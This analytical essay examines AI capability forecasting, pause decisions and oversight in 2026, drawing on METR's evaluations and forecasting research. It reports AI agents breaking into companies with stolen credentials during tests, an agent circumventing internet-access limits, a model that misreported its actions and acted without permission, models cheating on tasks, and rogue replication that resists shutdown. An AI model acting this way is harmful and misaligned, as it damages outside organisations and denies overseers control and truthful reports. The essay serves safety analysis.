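The stopping rule assumes that a checkpoint can do no harm before its test results arrive. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its data processing systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. This was about two months before OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking.

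Other developers had similar incidents. Google said Gemini hacked into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities, in one case by guessing passwords. Meta's model got onto the internet and hacked another company after what Meta called a misconfiguration in tests by an outside firm. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

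A developer therefore needs to know whether its test environment can contain a model before it runs the test. The capability level at which a model might escape that environment is also a threshold, and it may be lower than the published one. Better elicitation makes containment harder, because giving a model more tools and training it to hack makes the test more accurate but also more dangerous. Evaluators could start with weaker tools and isolated copies of real systems, and move to harder tests only after the model has done badly on the easier ones.

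During pretraining, a model only predicts text, so it has little chance to do damage until somebody runs a checkpoint and gives it tools. A model in reinforcement learning on programming or hacking tasks acts throughout the run, so it could do something dangerous between two tests. Pretraining checkpoints are therefore safer to produce, but they are harder to assess because much of their ability has yet to develop.

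A delay after training gives staff time to test a finished model before they use it for research, but it cannot prevent harm during the run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that its chief executive wants legislation to extend the delay to 60 to 90 days.

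### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some dangerous actions are so rare that an ordinary test would miss them. If each of the three break-ins that Anthropic found happened in its own evaluation run, the rate would be one in 47,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would then have a 98 percent chance of showing none.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks before they occur. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when every sampled response is harmless, because a query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts is more worrying than one that produces it once in a billion.

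They then looked at how the most dangerous queries get worse as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, so that Q(1,000) is roughly what to expect from the worst of 1,000 queries. For large n, they found that it approximately follows

−ln Q(n) = A·n^(−k)

where A and k are positive constants, which they fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the sample. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval had the same form, with training compute in place of the number of queries.

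For example, suppose that Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The logarithm of Q shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in queries, so Q(10,000) would be about 1 in 460 and Q(100,000) about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no problem, but someone who tried 100,000 could expect to find one that works about once in 60 tries.

The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of sample sizes and models, the average error was a factor of about 50, although some of the probabilities were extremely small. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that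 assumed a log-normal distribution.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as seeking power, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst case. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

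A developer could use this method at each checkpoint to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need, or how often a model might try to leave its test environment during a long run. It would reduce the part of the elicitation gap that comes from testing too few queries. But each forecast covers only one checkpoint, so the developer would have to make a new one each time and still allow for the model's gains before the next checkpoint. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, while real attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, and a popular model handles billions of queries a day.

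## What have real decisions to continue or pause rested on?

The action premise of the optimist argument is that a developer will act on its forecast, and will stop or wait when the forecast nears a danger threshold. When developers restricted or paused training in 2026, they mostly cited a test result, a security incident, or safeguards that weren't ready, rather than a forecast. The clearest public case of a forecast being used to clear further development came from METR, an outside evaluator that could not approve or stop a run.

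### METR's six-month forecast

In November 2025, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI could go on developing models for another six months without the models gaining either of two dangerous abilities. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and keeps them when people try to shut it down.

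After evaluating GPT-5, METR had already cleared further "incremental development", which it defined as an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR came to see this definition as circular because it assumed the next improvement would be small. The new forecast covered a period of time instead, so it had to include an estimate of how much OpenAI's models could improve in that period.

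METR started from the model's time horizon, which it measured at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a different time horizon for the model and a different growth rate for OpenAI's models, and METR projected each pair forward. It started the growth 60 days before the model's release because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in-house. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value.

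METR used 20 hours as its final bound because it believed that most ways of extrapolating from its data would give a lower figure. At four months per doubling, this is about 2.3 months of progress beyond the original bound.

The last step was to compare the bound with the level of concern. METR judged that a time horizon of 20 hours was still too low for either danger, but didn't say what time horizon would be high enough. The bound left four months of progress to spare if the dangerous level was 40 hours, but little more than one month if it was 25 hours.

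In support of its judgment, METR argued that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer longer than that, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. It also expected the model to fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to automate engineering almost completely, because checking and correcting AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, that checking would keep the speedup below ten.

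METR also argued that models usually do worse in practice than on tests. Models that could solve many hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine. This was a good reason to think that the time horizon overstated the danger in 2025. But to extend the argument to the next six months, METR had to assume that practical skill would continue to lag behind test scores.

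### What the forecast left out

METR's forecast assumed that there would be no break in the trend, although METR couldn't rule one out, for example because of a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computation. The chance of exceeding the 97.5th percentile bound of 13 hours 25 minutes is therefore 2.5 percent only if the old trend continues. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of a break within six months, and half of such breaks would have carried a model past the bound. The chance of exceeding it would then have been about 7 percent, mostly because of the possible break.

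The result also depended on how METR scored the tests. When it counted cheating as success and removed seven tasks it considered faulty, the model's time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR thought this was still far from concerning, which was reasonable for the existing model. But applying the same fivefold allowance to this higher starting point gives a bound of about 26 hours, above the 20 hours METR had judged safe.

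METR relied on OpenAI for some of the assumptions. OpenAI assured METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities, that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that OpenAI had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also provided confidential information that METR used to justify the 20-hour bound. METR accepted these statements without independently verifying them.

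One of OpenAI's assurances was that the measured capabilities were consistent with trends based on the increase in effective training compute. OpenAI therefore seems to have had some forecast, but METR's account doesn't include the predicted values, so readers can't calculate the error.

### Did the bound hold?

METR based its growth rates on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's later models are the fairest test. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure. If OpenAI had the model in-house 60 days earlier, as METR's method allowed for, this is roughly an April result. It is about one month of progress short of 13 hours 25 minutes.

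The bound therefore appears to have held, but the interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to be sure. If errors above the central estimate follow the upper half of a bell curve, there is about a one-in-five chance that the true time horizon was above even 20 hours. Under the lenient scoring of cheating, the estimate was far above the bound.

METR had some warning of this problem. In its 2025 evaluation, it checked how long a time horizon its tasks could measure by using a hypothetical model that matched the best real model's result on each task. The hypothetical model's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks, and METR thought both figures were biased upward. The 20-hour bound was therefore longer than any time horizon METR had shown it could measure.

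Anthropic's models came closer to the bound, and one may have passed it. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. But METR had changed its task suite by then, and Costa's comparison suggests that gains, measured in doublings, look about 1.2 times as large on the new version. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored the same on both versions, the original bound would be about 18 hours on the new one. Opus 4.6 was below that, and Mythos Preview could have been above or below it.

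A high score for Mythos Preview wouldn't make METR's forecast wrong, because the forecast was for a different company. But anyone worried about the most capable model in the world needs a bound that covers every developer. If four developers each had an independent 2.5 percent chance of exceeding their bounds, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10 percent.

One success is also very weak evidence for the 2.5 percent figure. By the calculation that gave 300 clean forecasts for a 1 percent rate, one clean forecast rules out only exceedance rates above 95 percent.

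OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 because of a model's hacking ability, but METR had not assessed the risk of misuse. Even a perfect forecast of the two dangers METR did cover would not have been enough to justify continuing a run that made a model better at breaking into computers.

### The decisions of 2026

The table shows what developers cited in the main public decisions of the second half of 2026.

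| Decision | Date | What the developer cited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows development of Astra | 7 August | A measurement: internal tests and expert assessments |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and keeps its largest run on hold | 18 August | An incident, a measurement and unfinished safeguards |
| OpenAI restarts the largest run | 28 August | Its earlier conditions concerned behaviour, safeguards and alignment |
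| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | An incident and unfinished safeguards |
| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | A measurement: the model behaved worse than its predecessor |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | November to January | Unfinished safeguards |

OpenAI explained the first of these decisions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On the evening of 6 August, it concluded from expert assessments and several days of tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. The tests had shown significant advances in hacking and unsupervised programming. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. It also reported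 that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

This sequence is awkward for the optimist argument. If OpenAI had forecast that Astra might reach the Critical level, it could have prepared the safeguards before the model had the ability. If it hadn't, its forecasts missed the ability that mattered most. OpenAI may have expected to reach the level eventually but not so soon, which would be the kind of upward error the argument has to exclude. It might also have made an accurate private forecast but failed to act on it, judging that it could wait for the test results before restricting development.

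On 18 August, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. It also said that rapid progress in its internal research had made work on safeguards more urgent. That statement was the closest the company came to citing a forecast, since rapid progress matters mainly because of the models it will lead to.

The pause was also only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on products. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments, which it said had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computation used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the engineering work and the delay to the models, so it covers only a small part of the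 cost of waiting, W, in the break-even rule.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security, it first wanted to use smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test the safeguards, and look for more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI must therefore have based the restart mainly on its safeguards and the models' behaviour, rather than on an expectation that its models would stay below that threshold.

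Predicting a large model's behaviour from smaller runs still requires a forecast, but of alignment instead of capability. GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this could be difficult too. Mowshowitz, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI found the model more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so even a small step can make a model's behaviour worse. OpenAI hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model, so it abandoned the release but not the line of training.

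OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which one of its agents got around the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's later essay about keeping people in control described the pause as time for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Both explanations can be true, because the incident revealed a safeguard that needed fixing. Neither explanation concerns how capable the paused models would become.

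Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of a decision based on unfinished safeguards. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

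The delay may push back dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project in which the median setback is only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the model is roughly right, the delay adds almost nothing to Anthropic's margin, and the delay's value depends on whether the company uses the time to build better safeguards.

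These cases can't show how often developers rely on forecasts. A company that continues because its forecast is far below a threshold has little reason to announce it, whereas a pause affects customers and investors and usually needs explaining. A pause also takes less evidence to justify, since one alarming test result may be enough. Forecasts could therefore play a large part in decisions that companies don't make public. But the optimist argument depends on developers stopping because of a forecast, before the dangerous ability exists, and no public case is a clear example of that.

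### What do the rules ask of a forecast?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring the kind of forecast that the optimist argument needs. Developers can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define risk levels and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

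The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. These are much the same as the elicitation gap, the gain between tests and the forecast error. But the code sets no number for any of them and only requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk. One developer could choose a margin of two months of progress and another ten, as long as each could justify its choice.

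In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing its most serious risks.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so this exception could apply most of the time. Even a precise forecast that a model would be dangerous might not lead to a pause. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining shows that it may still wait voluntarily, but outsiders can't count on that in the way the action premise requires.

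The policy doesn't set a maximum forecast error either, and Anthropic has no fixed result to forecast until it specifies the tests for its thresholds.

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training focus more on how a model behaves and whether the company can contain it. Mowshowitz lists items including analysing earlier runs, stress-testing the model's alignment, being able to pause a run and return to an earlier state, and investigating and disclosing incidents. None of the items he lists limits how wrong a capability forecast can be.

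Mowshowitz would like OpenAI to do everything on the list, but he doesn't think it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This change would be valuable to forecasters, because failed attempts are more common than successful ones and would provide more data about what models try to do.

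Mowshowitz also quotes a sharper objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI starts from the assumption that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan wants the company to train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. A literal guarantee would require an exceedance probability of zero, which no forecast can provide. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so, but he sees potentially unbounded damage as very different. His position is similar to the break-even rule, in which the tolerated probability falls as the average harm rises.

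### A waiting period instead of a forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before new AI can work on future models a "speed limit". The wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's own 14-day version may also lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

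A waiting period is attractive mainly because it doesn't need a forecast. The developer trains the model, finds out how capable it is, and has some time to test it before it can speed up work on the next one. Someone still has to decide whether the new model is significantly more capable than the last, but that is easier than measuring how far it is from a danger threshold, because errors from the choice of tasks largely cancel when the same tests are used for both models.

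A waiting period slows progress, which gives people more time to react, but it doesn't ensure that any particular run stays below a capability threshold. A model that is dangerous when its training ends is still dangerous during the 60- or 90-day wait, and the developer can continue training other models with the help of older ones.

Lifland used a model to roughly estimate the slowdown if the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. He supports the idea but wants a longer waiting period because he believes many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

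Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is, and Amodei's first call for a slowdown to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the new offer, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

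The fog comparison fits the threshold problem, because driving more slowly helps only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. A waiting period of 60 or 90 days is most useful if the developer has tests that can detect a dangerous ability within that time. If its tests have saturated, the developer may not learn much from the wait.

Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier more directly does depend on thresholds. The government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set these levels and that his essay proposes no values for them. To block training before a model reaches a level, the agency would need a forecast or tests of checkpoints, and some idea of how wrong these could be.

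Lifland would rather limit the computation that companies can use for AI research, which wouldn't require anyone to predict what a model can do. He agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous training, but given the state of risk assessment, he sees no way to avoid contested judgment calls. If he is right, requiring forecasts to be precise might only move the dispute to whether developers estimate their own error honestly.

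None of these rules and proposals states how precise a capability forecast has to be.

### Can outsiders check?

Outsiders who want to judge these decisions have to trust the companies for most of the facts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining and nobody will see the day it begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The essay also complains that Anthropic draws the line between capabilities research and the safety research that the 14-day rule exempts.

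In a filing to investors on 26 October, Anthropic had already said that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, which is some independent reason to believe in the delay, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something. It is less convinced that the delay hurt Anthropic much, because the products due before the stock market listing came out anyway.

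OpenAI's pauses raise the same difficulty, because the company says it has to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Its competitors could say the same about OpenAI. A common measure helps only if others can check it. According to InfoCom, third parties can't verify the loss figures that OpenAI published as a step towards shared standards, because the figures come from its internal code.

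Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, could check much of this by confirming when a run started, reading the forecast that staff made beforehand and comparing it with the result. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving such evaluators roughly the access an employee has, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully done so, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that written risk assessments are enough on their own, since a company could game them fairly easily if it wanted to.

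Confidentiality can affect a forecast. In METR's 2025 evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
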